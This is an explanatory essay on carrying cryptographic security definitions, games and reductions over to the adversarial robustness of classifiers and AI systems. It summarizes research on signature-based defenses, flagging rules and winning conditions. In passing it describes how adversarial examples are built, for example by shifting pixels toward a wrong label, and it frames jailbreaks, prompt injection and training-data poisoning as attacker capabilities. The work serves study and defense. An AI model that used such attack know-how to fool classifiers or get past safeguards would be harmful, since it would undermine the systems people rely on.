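# What provable-security definitions of adversarial robustness would require

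## How cryptography proves security, and what an adversarial example is

In provable security, cryptographers define exactly what it means to break a scheme, then prove that no attacker with realistic computing power can do it if some well-studied mathematical problem is as hard as it appears. An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier, such as a photograph, that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have been finding such inputs for neural networks since about 2013, and nobody has a defense for practical image classifiers with a guarantee like those in cryptography. Whether one is possible depends on how those guarantees work and what the defender of a classifier would have to promise.

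### From schemes and attacks to definitions

Until the early 1980s, cryptographers could gain confidence in a scheme only by watching clever people fail to break it (Rogaway, 2004, *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*). Block (2026), in *Advanced Crypto*, summarizes this process as construct, break, patch, repeat. A scheme that no one had broken might have been secure, or it might have had a flaw that no one had found yet.

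The change came with *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982). The leading public-key schemes of the time, RSA and a variant by Michael Rabin, used trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo without a secret piece of information. Nobody knew how to break either scheme, but Goldwasser and Micali pointed out two gaps. A function that is hard to undo on random numbers might be easy to undo on the particular numbers that encode English sentences. And even if the whole message stayed hidden, parts of it might leak, perhaps every other bit. They compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief, since close family will still recognize the wearer and strangers can still note height and hair color.

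Their remedy began with a definition of an adversary's advantage. Take any yes-or-no property of the message that is easy to compute, and suppose that it holds with probability p, where p is at least one half. Someone who always guesses "yes" is right with probability p. An adversary has an ε advantage if, after seeing the encrypted message, the adversary can guess right with probability greater than p + ε. A secure scheme allows no such advantage for any property. Trapdoor functions fail this test because they always encrypt a given message as the same number. Whether that number is even is therefore a property of the message, and anyone who sees the number can tell. Goldwasser and Micali used coin tosses in encryption so that each message has many possible encryptions. They then proved that anyone with an advantage against their scheme could also decide whether a given number is a perfect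 square modulo the product of two unknown primes, a problem that Gauss had discussed in 1801 and for which they knew of no efficient procedure.

Rogaway adds that this history is simplified and that no one paper deserves all the credit. Rogaway also estimates that by 2004 about half of the papers at cryptography's top conferences followed the pattern of definition, scheme and proof.

### The parts of a security proof

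A security game is a fixed procedure between a challenger and an attacker, which the attacker either wins or loses. In the basic game for encryption, the attacker names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger draws a secret key, flips a coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, encrypts m_b and gives the attacker the resulting ciphertext. The attacker wins by guessing b correctly. Villar (2025) notes in *Security Models Notes* that cryptographers have shown security in this game to be equivalent to hiding every property of the message. One direction is easy to prove, because an attacker who could extract some property from the ciphertext would win the game by naming two messages that differ in it.

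A security definition must also specify the class of attackers. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that secrecy against unlimited computing power requires a key at least as long as the message. With a shorter key, an attacker can try every key and see which messages remain possible. But trying every λ-bit key takes about 2^λ steps, so cryptographers usually consider only efficient attackers, whose running time or circuit size stays below some polynomial in λ. This λ is called the security parameter, a number such as the key length that a designer raises to make attacks harder. *Computational Secrecy* (Kalai, 2025) stresses that honest users run in a fixed polynomial time, such as λ², while security must hold against attackers who run in any polynomial time.

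The attacker's advantage is how far the chance of winning exceeds the chance that needs no skill, which in the encryption game is 1/2. Requiring an advantage of zero would be too strict, since an attacker can guess a key at random and will be right with probability 2^−λ. The usual requirement is that the advantage be negligible, meaning that for every polynomial p, it is less than 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough. So 2^−λ is negligible, but even 1/λ¹⁰⁰ is not. The definition is this strict because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most q, then m attempts succeed with probability at most m·q. Albrecht, in *Definitions!*, notes that a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible. An efficient attacker can make only polynomially many attempts, so if q is negligible, the chance that any of them succeeds is negligible too.

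All of this describes what happens as λ grows, but a real product has one fixed key length. Practitioners therefore often state security concretely, as a bound on the advantage of any attacker who takes at most a given number of steps. A common target is 2^128 steps. Karpman (2023), in *Definitions*, calculates that evaluating a function 2^128 times in 34 years would require about 280 million gigawatts of power, even with machines that each perform 2^50 evaluations a second on 1,000 watts.

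The last step is to connect the game to a problem that mathematicians have studied. A hardness assumption is the unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a stated problem. A reduction is a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of that problem. For a reduction to work, Villar requires that an efficient attack yield an efficient solver and that a non-negligible advantage in the game yield a non-negligible advantage on the problem. If the problem is hard, then no efficient attack has a non-negligible advantage in the game.

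### A short proof in full

The simplest encryption scheme is the one-time pad. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length using exclusive-or, written ⊕, which outputs 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The message 00011 under the key 10111 becomes 10100, and applying the key again restores the message. Because the key is uniformly random, every ciphertext is equally likely whatever the message, so the ciphertext carries no information about the message. The drawback is that the key must be as long as the message, which Shannon proved is unavoidable for any scheme with this property.

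A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic function G that stretches λ random bits into a longer string of n bits, such that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from n truly random bits. An algorithm used to tell them apart is called a distinguisher. It outputs 1 or 0, and its advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on a string from G and on a random string. Rogaway gives the example of a bad generator that always outputs 200 zeros. A distinguisher that outputs 1 exactly when it receives 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2^−200 against it.

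Now let the sender use G(k) as the mask, so that the ciphertext is G(k) ⊕ m and the shared key k has only λ bits. Kalai (2025), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, proves this scheme secure as the first reduction of an MIT course. Suppose that some efficient attacker A wins the encryption game with probability at least 1/2 + ε. From A one can build a distinguisher B for the generator. B receives a string r, which came either from G or from fair coin flips, and proceeds as follows:

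1. B runs A, which names two messages m₀ and m₁.
2. B flips a coin to choose b, computes c = r ⊕ m_b, and gives c to A.
3. A returns a guess b′. If b′ = b, B outputs 1, meaning "pseudorandom". Otherwise B outputs 0, meaning "random".

If r came from G, then A is playing exactly the game against the real scheme. It guesses right with probability at least 1/2 + ε, and so B outputs 1 with at least that probability. If r is truly random, then A is looking at a one-time pad. The ciphertext is independent of b, A guesses right with probability exactly 1/2, and so does B output 1. The gap between the two cases is

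(1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε,

so B's advantage against the generator is at least ε. B also takes barely longer than A, since all it adds is a coin flip, an exclusive-or and a comparison. If G is a pseudorandom generator, B's advantage must be negligible. Then ε is negligible as well, and no efficient attacker learns anything useful about the message.

The proof does not depend on how A works internally, so unlike testing, it covers attacks that nobody has yet imagined as well as those people have tried.

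### What such a proof does not show

Ciampi (2023) writes in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that the masked scheme can still be broken only if someone finds a weakness in G or the definition turns out to be too weak.

No one can currently rule out a weakness in G. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then no encryption scheme of this kind is secure. Proving such a scheme secure without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

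Definitions can also fail by leaving out more ordinary attacks. In the game above, the attacker sees one ciphertext. If the sender masks two messages with the same G(k), anyone can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the masks and get m₁ ⊕ m₂. An eavesdropper who knows one message can then recover the other, and Kalai notes that attackers have done similar things in reality. The proof still holds, but it doesn't cover reuse of G(k). It also doesn't cover tampering. Someone who flips the third bit of the ciphertext flips the third bit of the decrypted message, without learning that bit's value. The game also leaves out attacks through physical access to a device, which Karpman lists separately from black-box attacks.

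A security definition can even be met by a scheme that leaves the message unprotected. Albrecht considers the requirement that an attacker who sees the ciphertext should not learn the key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and outputs the message unchanged meets this requirement perfectly.

### One-way functions and digital signatures

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Formally, some polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) from x, but an efficient attacker who receives f(x), for an x drawn at random from the strings of λ bits, has only a negligible chance of finding any input x′ with f(x′) = f(x). The definition is limited to efficient attackers because one with unlimited time can always invert f by trying every input. One candidate is squaring modulo the product of two large primes, which Rabin showed to be as hard to invert as the product is to factor. Inversion has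 to be hard for random inputs because keys are random, so a problem that is hard only on rare, specially built instances is no use. *Crypto Basics 1* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026) describes the existence of one-way functions as widely believed but unproven. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP might hold even if no one-way functions exist. From this one assumption cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators, and hence the scheme above, among much else.

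A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since. *Signature Schemes* (Kalai, 2025) defines it by three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, the second signs a message with the signing key, and the third uses the verification key to accept or reject a signature. In the forgery game, the attacker receives the verification key and may ask for signatures on messages of its choice, using earlier answers to choose later messages. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message the challenger never signed, and the scheme is secure if the attacker's chance of winning is negligible. Leslie Lamport showed in 1979 how to build a simple version from any one-way function f. For each bit position of the message, the signer draws two random strings, one for 0 and one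 for 1, and publishes f of each. To sign, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit. Changing even one bit requires a string the signer never revealed, and finding one means inverting f. This version is safe for only one signature, but cryptographers can extend it to many.

### Adversarial examples

Haim (2021) gives a standard illustration in *Introduction To Adversarial Examples*. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a pig with 98.6% confidence. After someone adds a pattern multiplied by 0.02, the picture still looks like a pig to a person, but the classifier labels it an airliner with 99.0% confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", described the cause as "an imperceptible non-random perturbation". An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can compute whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the wrong label's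 score, and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it.

In the most common definition, an adversarial example for an input x with true label y is a nearby input x′ to which the classifier gives a label other than y. "Nearby" means that the distance between x and x′ is within the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The distance might be measured as the number of pixels changed, or as the largest change to any single pixel. It is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, which nobody has a formula for.

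### Three kinds of robustness claim

When researchers call a classifier robust, they often mean that they ran known attacks within a stated budget and measured how often the classifier still gave the right label. This figure is only an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, because an untried attack might do better. For years, defenses tested this way and stronger attacks have followed one another, much as ciphers and ways to break them did before 1982. Computer Science 161 (2026), a university course that covers attacks on machine learning, still taught that providing robustness rigorously is "largely unresolved".

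Certified robustness is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. The proof holds whatever the attacker's computing power, so the closest equivalent in cryptography is Shannon's perfect secrecy. Like perfect secrecy, it may be too strong a requirement. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that changes somewhat larger than the certified distance could still fool the classifiers of the time while the images looked the same to a person. For some kinds of data, no classifier with appreciable error can withstand much larger changes. Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. A standard bound shows that, whatever the pattern of errors, at least 99% of all strings are within about 300 bit flips, or 3% of the bits, of a misclassified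 string. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency in high dimensions for almost every point to be close to any set that is not tiny. Several groups have used it to show that adversarial examples are inevitable for idealized distributions. Their results do not settle whether the same is true of photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs.

Computational robustness is a weaker guarantee. It allows adversarial examples to exist, even close to almost every input, but requires that no efficient attacker can find them with more than a small probability. Encryption with a short key is secure in the same sense. The ciphertext determines a great deal about the message, and the scheme is secure only because nobody can carry out the search needed to recover it. Garg and colleagues argue that classifiers could be protected similarly, because the number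 of ways to alter a high-dimensional input is exponentially large.

But a large search space does not by itself make a search hard. The pig photograph can be altered in an enormous number of ways, yet by following the classifier's scores, the attacker quickly finds an alteration that works. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, two of the coauthors, had already proved that when the parts of an input are statistically independent and distance is the number of parts changed, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples with relatively small changes. Random bit strings meet the independence condition, so limiting the attacker to polynomial time does not protect a classifier that takes them as input.

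Garg and colleagues therefore had to build a learning task in which the search is provably hard. They start from any classifier that is right on most untouched inputs but has adversarial examples near many of them, and attach to every input a short digital signature of that input. The new classifier checks the signature first. If the check fails, it abstains, outputting a special symbol in place of a label. Otherwise it returns the old classifier's answer. An attacker who alters the input must now forge a valid signature for the altered version. An efficient attacker can therefore do hardly any better than the clean error, the share of untouched inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker with unlimited time can find the signature by exhaustive search and succeed about as often as against the old classifier. The full construction has to deal with where the keys come from, and it requires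 honest inputs to arrive already signed, which is not true of photographs. Still, it was the first proof that computational hardness can help a classifier.

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against a classifier, and the inputs can be generated efficiently, then one can use the classifier to generate logical formulas that almost always have solutions, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. Anyone who claims that a classifier is more robust against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones is therefore relying on a hardness assumption, stated or not. They left open whether such robustness is achievable for a practical task like image classification.

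## The security game for a classifier

To prove that signatures protect a classifier, Garg and colleagues first had to define protection. They used a security game modeled on the ones cryptographers use for digital signatures. The game is a useful starting point because it is short and a computer can run every line of it.

### The game line by line

The game concerns a distribution D of labeled inputs (x, y) and a learning algorithm L that turns labeled examples into a classifier h. The number n, which sets the length of an input, serves as the security parameter. The perturbation budget b is the number of positions in the input that the attacker may change, though another measure of distance would work as well. The game has three steps:

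1. The challenger draws m independent labeled examples from D and runs L on them to get h.
2. The challenger draws one more pair (x, y) from D and gives it to the attacker.
3. The attacker, who may query h on any input and draw more samples from D, outputs an input x′.

If x′ = x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y. If x′ ≠ x, the attacker wins when all of the following hold:

- x′ differs from x in at most b positions.
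- h(x′) ≠ y.
- h(x′) is not ⋆, the symbol that h outputs when it abstains.

Because the challenger trains from scratch in the first step, the attacker's chance of winning is an average over training runs as well as test inputs. A 5% chance could mean that every run yields a classifier the attacker can fool on one input in twenty, or that one run in twenty yields a classifier the attacker can always fool. Garg and colleagues mention a two-parameter version, borrowed from learning theory, that separates these cases. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training yields a classifier that efficient attackers can fool with probability at most ε. A company that trains one classifier and ships a million copies needs this version. In both versions, the attacker has no influence on the training examples, so the game does not cover poisoning, where someone plants bad data before training.

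In the second step, the challenger draws the test input, and the attacker must use it. An attacker who could choose the input would only need to find one natural photograph that the classifier already gets wrong, and a classifier with a clean error of 1% gets many wrong. The attacker also learns the correct label, but this adds little information, since anyone can see that a picture shows a pig.

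The third step gives the attacker black-box access. Formally, the attacker is a circuit with special gates that return h's output on an input, so a limit on the circuit's size also limits the number of queries. Garg and colleagues note that the attacker could have white-box access instead, provided the classifier's description has polynomial size. One could also restrict the attacker further, for example to changing only a certain part of an image.

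Deciding who won takes little work. The challenger counts the changed positions, runs h on x′ and compares the answer with y, the label of the original input. It doesn't need the true label of x′, which some other winning conditions require. If L runs in polynomial time and an efficient program can sample from D, one can therefore run the whole game. For photographs, a large enough pool of labeled pictures could replace the sampling program. Anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can prove it by playing repeatedly and winning more often than the definition allows. The cryptographer Moni Naor called security notions with this property falsifiable, and not all games in cryptography have it.

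### Why abstention can be an error or a defense

The attacker can win by returning the original input unchanged if the classifier abstains on it (outputs ⋆), because ⋆ is not the right label. If the classifier abstains on an altered input, it has detected the tampering and the attacker loses.

If the three conditions for altered inputs applied to all inputs, a classifier that always abstained would be perfectly robust but useless. A classifier that mislabels 2% of natural inputs and abstains on another 3% has a clean error of 5%, but the attacker might win only 2% of the time, so the classifier would appear to do better under attack than without one. Garg and colleagues prevent this by treating altered and unaltered inputs separately, so that the attacker can win on the full 5% by leaving the inputs unchanged.

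The rule also favors the defender by letting the classifier refuse any altered input without penalty, even one with a single harmless change. A defender can therefore do well by detecting changes without classifying the altered inputs correctly, as the signature construction does. That would be little help to a self-driving car that has to read a scratched traffic sign. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that such a system has to output some label. Their second construction never abstains, but it works only for a learning problem designed for the purpose, whereas the signature construction can start from any classifier.

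### From the game to a definition

The adversarial risk of a learner is the best attacker's chance of winning:

AdvRisk(L; b, s) = sup Pr[A wins],

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all attackers A that change at most b positions and whose circuits have size at most s. Without the limit s, this becomes AdvRisk(L; b), the risk from attackers with unlimited computing power. An attacker who always returns the input unchanged wins with probability equal to the clean error, Pr[h(x) ≠ y]. So

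clean error ≤ AdvRisk(L; b, s) ≤ AdvRisk(L; b).

The difference between the last two quantities is what the defender gains from the limit on the attacker's computing power.

Garg and colleagues call L a computationally robust learner with risk at most R(n), against attackers with budget b(n), if for every polynomial s(n) there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

AdvRisk(L; b(n), s(n)) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

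In one version of the paper, the right-hand side is a product, R(n)·negl(n), which must be a slip. The product would be negligible, so no classifier with a fixed clean error of even 1% could qualify. The proof for the signature construction also ends with the sum of the clean error and a negligible term.

The negligible function may depend on s, so an attacker with a larger circuit may do better when n is small, but any excess over R(n) must vanish quickly as n grows. If n and the circuit size are fixed, the definition can drop the negligible term and require the risk to be at most R. Garg and colleagues consider both forms equally valid.

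R(n) plays the same role as 1/2 in the encryption game, but the rules of that game fix the 1/2, while whoever claims robustness chooses R(n). Every learner is computationally robust with risk at most 1, so a claim of computational robustness means little until we know R(n) and how far it exceeds the clean error. In the signature construction, R(n) equals the clean error, which is the best possible result.

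The same definition applies when a fixed classifier replaces the learner, as in the theorem about signatures. Garg and colleagues specify the signature check, so no algorithm has to learn it from examples.

### An example where limiting computation gains nothing

Let the label y be a fair coin flip, and let the input be 101 noisy copies of y. Noise flips each copy independently with probability 0.3. The classifier outputs whichever value appears more often. Noise flips about 30 copies on average, and the classifier errs only if it flips at least 51, which happens about 1.3 times in 100,000.

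An attacker with budget b flips b of the copies that are still correct. If noise has spoiled W copies, the classifier now sees W + b wrong ones, so the attacker wins exactly when W ≥ 51 − b. The binomial distribution gives the chance of this:

| Budget b | Copies that noise must spoil | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 or more | 0.0013% |
| 10 | 41 or more | 1.5% |
| 20 | 31 or more | 48% |
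| 25 | 26 or more | 85% |

No attacker can do better, because b changes can add at most b wrong copies. The attack takes almost no computing, since the attacker only reads through the string and flips the first b bits that equal y. AdvRisk(L; b, s) therefore equals AdvRisk(L; b) as soon as s is large enough for this simple circuit, so a defender gains nothing by assuming that attackers are efficient.

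An attacker with a budget of 0.1n wins only if noise spoils at least 40% of the n copies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the probability of this is at most e^(−0.02n), which becomes negligible as n grows. The majority rule therefore meets the definition of computational robustness with R(n) = 0. It does so even against attackers with unlimited computing power, so it needs no hardness assumption. With a budget of 0.25n, however, the simple attack almost always succeeds for large n. The change comes at a budget of around 0.2n, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

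A hardness assumption can help only where adversarial examples exist but are hard to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, looked for such a case and found none for inputs with independent parts.

### Two broader games

The game so far suits an attacker who makes small changes to a given photograph. It does not suit one who can submit anything, such as someone who writes prompts for a language model or hides instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) defines a game in which the attacker may send arbitrary inputs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game for AI systems in general.

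| | Garg and colleagues | Gluch and colleagues | Villa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test input | The challenger, and the attacker alters it | The attacker | The attacker |
| Limit on the input | At most b changed positions | None | None |
| What the attacker sees | By default, only answers to queries | The model and the flagging rule, but not the rule's secret random bits | Depends on the capability flags |
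| Refusing to answer | An error on untouched inputs, a defense on altered ones | Not an option: a flag accompanies an answer | Depends on the validity predicate |
| Standard for a right answer | The label of the original input | A function that knows the valid answers to every input | A predicate that nobody can implement |

### Batches and a flagging rule

In the game of Gluch and colleagues, the defender trains a model f and a rule R that either flags an input or lets it pass. The defender publishes both but keeps R's random bits secret. The attacker studies f and R, then sends a batch of q inputs. The defender answers each input with f and runs R on it.

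The defender has what Gluch and colleagues call an adversarial defense if f very probably has a low clean error and if, for every attacker up to a stated circuit size, at least one of two conditions holds:

- **Robustness:** the expected share of wrong answers on the attacker's batch is below a stated bound.
- **Distinguishability:** R flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

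The game begins with a random choice of the learning task, meaning both the distribution of inputs and the correct answers. If the task were fixed, a defender's circuit could have the answers built in without any learning.

With no limit on the inputs, the attacker can draw labeled examples until f gets one wrong, and send that one. A rule that looked for signs of tampering would find none, since the input is natural. For classification, Gluch and colleagues construct a rule that can catch such cases, using a second labeling procedure whose random choices stay secret. Depending on a secret coin toss, the rule checks either whether the second procedure flags the input as suspicious or whether its label differs from f's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the labels differ, at least one is wrong. This reasoning does not hold for a system that writes text, because two different answers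 may both be good.

A flag does much less than abstention does in the earlier game, because a wrong answer still counts as wrong when R has flagged it. R may also flag any share of natural inputs, even half, as long as it flags hostile inputs at a different rate. Flagging everything achieves nothing, since the two rates are then equal. A defender can thus use distinguishability to detect an attack over many inputs without learning which inputs to reject.

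*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Turan and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier definition that is stricter about this. The defender raises or withholds a single alarm for the whole batch, and must not raise it for natural batches. An attacker who avoids the alarm may cause an error rate of at most seven times the permitted clean error. If the permitted clean error is 1%, for example, an undetected attacker can cause at most 7% wrong answers.

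A defense can satisfy the newer definition with very weak guarantees. Gluch and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable task with two labels has such a defense, unless a single attack fools all sufficiently small defenders. For one choice of parameters, the proof guarantees an error below 54% or a difference in flag rates of at least 0.001. That error bound is worse than the 50% error of a coin toss. If R flags about half of natural inputs, a difference of 0.001 amounts to two standard errors only after about a million inputs. Another choice lowers the error bound to 25%, but the difference in flag rates falls to 0.00005, which would take about 400 million inputs to detect by the same standard. These bounds apply to all such tasks, and a defense for a particular task might do much better.

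The proof also allows the defender's circuit size to be roughly the square of the attacker's. In encryption, by contrast, attackers may take far longer than honest users.

### A game for AI systems in general

Villa and colleagues describe classifiers, chatbots and agents as systems with two phases. In the learning phase, the system builds a model from data in one or more rounds. In the inference phase, it turns a prompt and a context into a result. The context might include the developer's instructions, stored documents or a tool's output.

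A predicate φ returns true if a result is valid for its prompt and context, and false otherwise. A valid result is correct, useful and harmless. If a user asks which meeting is next and the system replies that it is the one after the current meeting, φ returns false because the reply is correct but useless.

The attacker always chooses the prompt. Four flags set any further capabilities:

- *see_model* lets the attacker inspect the model.
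- *black_box* lets the attacker query it.
- *inject_learn* lets the attacker replace training data.
- *inject_infer* lets the attacker choose the context.

One game can therefore represent poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in data that the model reads). The attacker wins if φ is false for the final result and a second predicate, ψ, does not mark the attack as trivial. ψ excludes wins such as that of an attacker who controls all the training data, who could teach a system that elephants can fly and then ask it whether they can. When the attacker has no part in training, no attack counts as trivial.

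Villa and colleagues define performance without an attacker in a separate game. An efficient algorithm that can read the world's data, but not the model, chooses a prompt and a context. The system is p-complete if, for every such algorithm, the result is valid with probability at least p. The attacker's advantage in the security game is then

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p),

and the system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

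The result of this subtraction depends on which p is used. Because p is only a lower bound, a system that is 0.95-complete is also 0.5-complete, and with p = 0.5, an attacker who wins half the time has no advantage. A security claim should therefore use the largest provable p. This may be well below the system's accuracy on a test set, since completeness has to hold for every efficient algorithm that chooses prompts, including one that trains its own copy of the system and searches for prompts that the copy gets wrong.

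A separate completeness requirement does help to expose security definitions that only a useless system can meet. Villa and colleagues give an example about the secrecy of training data. Suppose that nobody who inspects a cat-and-dog classifier can tell which of two examples was in its training set with an advantage above ε. Now swap the labels of its n training pictures one at a time. Each swap can change the classifier's behavior only slightly, yet after n swaps it should call every cat a dog. If training does not depend on what the two labels are called, it follows that

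p ≤ 1/2 + nε.

For negligible ε and polynomial n, the classifier is hardly better than a coin toss.

Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ, and that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what it should be. The challenger in this broader game therefore cannot judge the outcome by running a program, as it can in the game of Garg and colleagues. The game also has no perturbation budget. An attacker who can inspect a classifier with a 1% clean error can run it on labeled pictures until it makes a mistake, then submit that picture. To limit the attacker to small changes to a given photograph, one would have to build that limit into φ.

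### Combining two components

Villa and colleagues use their game to prove a theorem about systems with two components. Suppose φ requires both φ₁ and φ₂. A "creative" component proposes a result that should satisfy φ₂, and a "boring" component accepts or rejects it according to φ₁. If the boring component rejects it, the system returns an empty result. By the theorem, the combined system is complete and secure if both components are. The proof is a reduction that turns an attacker on the whole system into an attacker on either component by simulating the other one.

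If the components are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the whole is at least (p₁ + p₂ − 1)-complete, and an attacker's chance of winning against the whole is at most the sum of the chances against the parts. For example, two components that are each 0.95-complete and 0.01-secure make a system that is at least 0.90-complete and that an attacker can beat at most 12% of the time. The reduction does not connect either component to a hardness assumption, so a designer still has to prove in some other way that each one is secure.

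The empty result also causes a difficulty. Let φ₁ be harmlessness and φ₂ helpfulness, and suppose the creative component writes a helpful but harmful answer. The boring component correctly rejects it, and the user gets nothing. Both components have worked correctly, but an empty result is not helpful. The proof sketch counts every failure of the system as a failure of one of its components, which is right only if φ accepts the empty result in this case. But if φ always accepts it, a system that never answers is perfectly complete and secure. Villa and colleagues do not specify when φ should accept an empty result. Garg and colleagues solved the corresponding problem by counting abstention as an error on untouched inputs and a defense on altered ones. That solution does not work here because the attacker writes the prompt, so there is no original to compare it with.

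## What counts as a successful attack

In the forgery game for digital signatures, anyone who has the verification key can confirm a win by running the verification algorithm. No such algorithm exists for confirming that a classifier has mislabeled an altered photograph. The correct label depends on what the photograph now shows, which a person usually judges. Garg and colleagues avoided the need for a human judge by comparing the classifier's answer with the label of the original photograph. Other researchers have used other winning conditions, and the same classifier can count as robust under one condition but not under another.

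### Four winning conditions

Let c(x) be the true label of an input x, h(x) the classifier's answer, and x′ the attacker's altered version, which must stay within the perturbation budget. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare h(x′) with. The main ones are:

| Condition | The attacker wins if |
|---|---|
| Original label | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
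| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Changed output | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Strict | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) and c(x′) = c(x) |

Under the error-region condition, the attacker has to move x into the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The strict condition also requires that the true label not change.

If no change within the budget can change the true label, the original-label, error-region and strict conditions are identical. If the classifier also labels x correctly, the changed-output condition is the same as the other three. Garg and colleagues expect the true labels of images and voice recordings to survive small changes. If they are right, the choice of condition hardly matters for such inputs.

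A two-bit example shows how far the conditions diverge when a small change can alter the true label. Suppose that the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely, that the true label is 1 for 11 and 0 for the rest, and that the attacker may flip one bit. The attacker's chance of winning against three classifiers is then:

| Classifier | Clean error | Original label | Error region | Changed output | Strict |
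|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Outputs the first bit | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always outputs 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The perfect classifier loses three times out of four under the original-label condition. For example, when the attacker changes 10 to 11, the correct label changes from 0 to 1. The classifier correctly outputs 1, but this condition counts that as a mistake. A classifier that always outputs 0 is perfectly robust under the changed-output condition, although it has learned nothing.

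The error-region and strict conditions differ on that last classifier because the attacker can turn 10 into 11 and still get the answer 0. Whether this should count as an attack depends on the application. It should for a virus scanner, because someone who turns a harmless program into a malicious one that the scanner still labels harmless has evaded the scanner.

Diochnos and colleagues proved that the gap can be large for rules of this kind, which output 1 only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has 10 bits, and a learner's list includes those 10 plus 90 irrelevant ones. On random inputs, its clean error is just under 0.1%. The classifier looks very robust because an attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change its output, but the attacker can make it wrong with about five flips by setting the 10 relevant bits to 1. The right answer is then 1, and the classifier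 almost always still outputs 0. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces overlong lists like this for many true rules. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region condition as the default because only it guarantees a real mistake.

The choice of condition also affects how to read theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable for random bit strings. Diochnos and colleagues proved their theorem for the error-region condition and did not show that the true label stays the same when the input is perturbed.

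### Distance as a stand-in for appearance

The original-label condition makes sense only if the budget rules out changes that alter the true label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the budget as a way of spreading labels. A person labels one picture, every picture within a certain distance gets the same label, and a computer can then judge any attack in that region.

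Many harmless changes fall outside the region. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most photographs it is a large change by all the usual distance measures, because so many pixels take on a neighbor's value. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its stated limit, which let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). They drew a straight line across each digit at a random position and angle. The digits remained readable, but half the time they needed no more than six tries to find a line that fooled the classifier. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, the classifier got every digit wrong.

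The region can also contain pictures that really show something else. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A classifier that still labels it a 3 is wrong. They call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's label stays the same when it should change.

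To find out how common these are, they altered 100 test digits automatically, moving each toward the most similar training image of a different digit. They also altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits. At 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% and the alterations by hand succeeded on 88%.

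Tramèr and colleagues then ran a classifier with certified robustness on the pictures made with the 0.4 budget. Its designers had proved that for 87% of test digits, no change within that budget could make it give a label other than the original. It gave the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, but it agreed with the people on only 63 of them, and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it uses the original-label condition with a budget large enough to change what people see, so the same classifier is easy to beat under the error-region condition.

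Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the digits that people relabeled at the 0.4 budget, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while a network built for robustness gave it 8% of the time. Networks trained against larger budgets matched people's labels less often than those trained against smaller ones. Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits because, in 2020, this was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large budgets. They expect the same trade-off for photographs. In one example, replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed the pixel values by as much, measured in straight-line distance, as adding random noise that nobody would notice.

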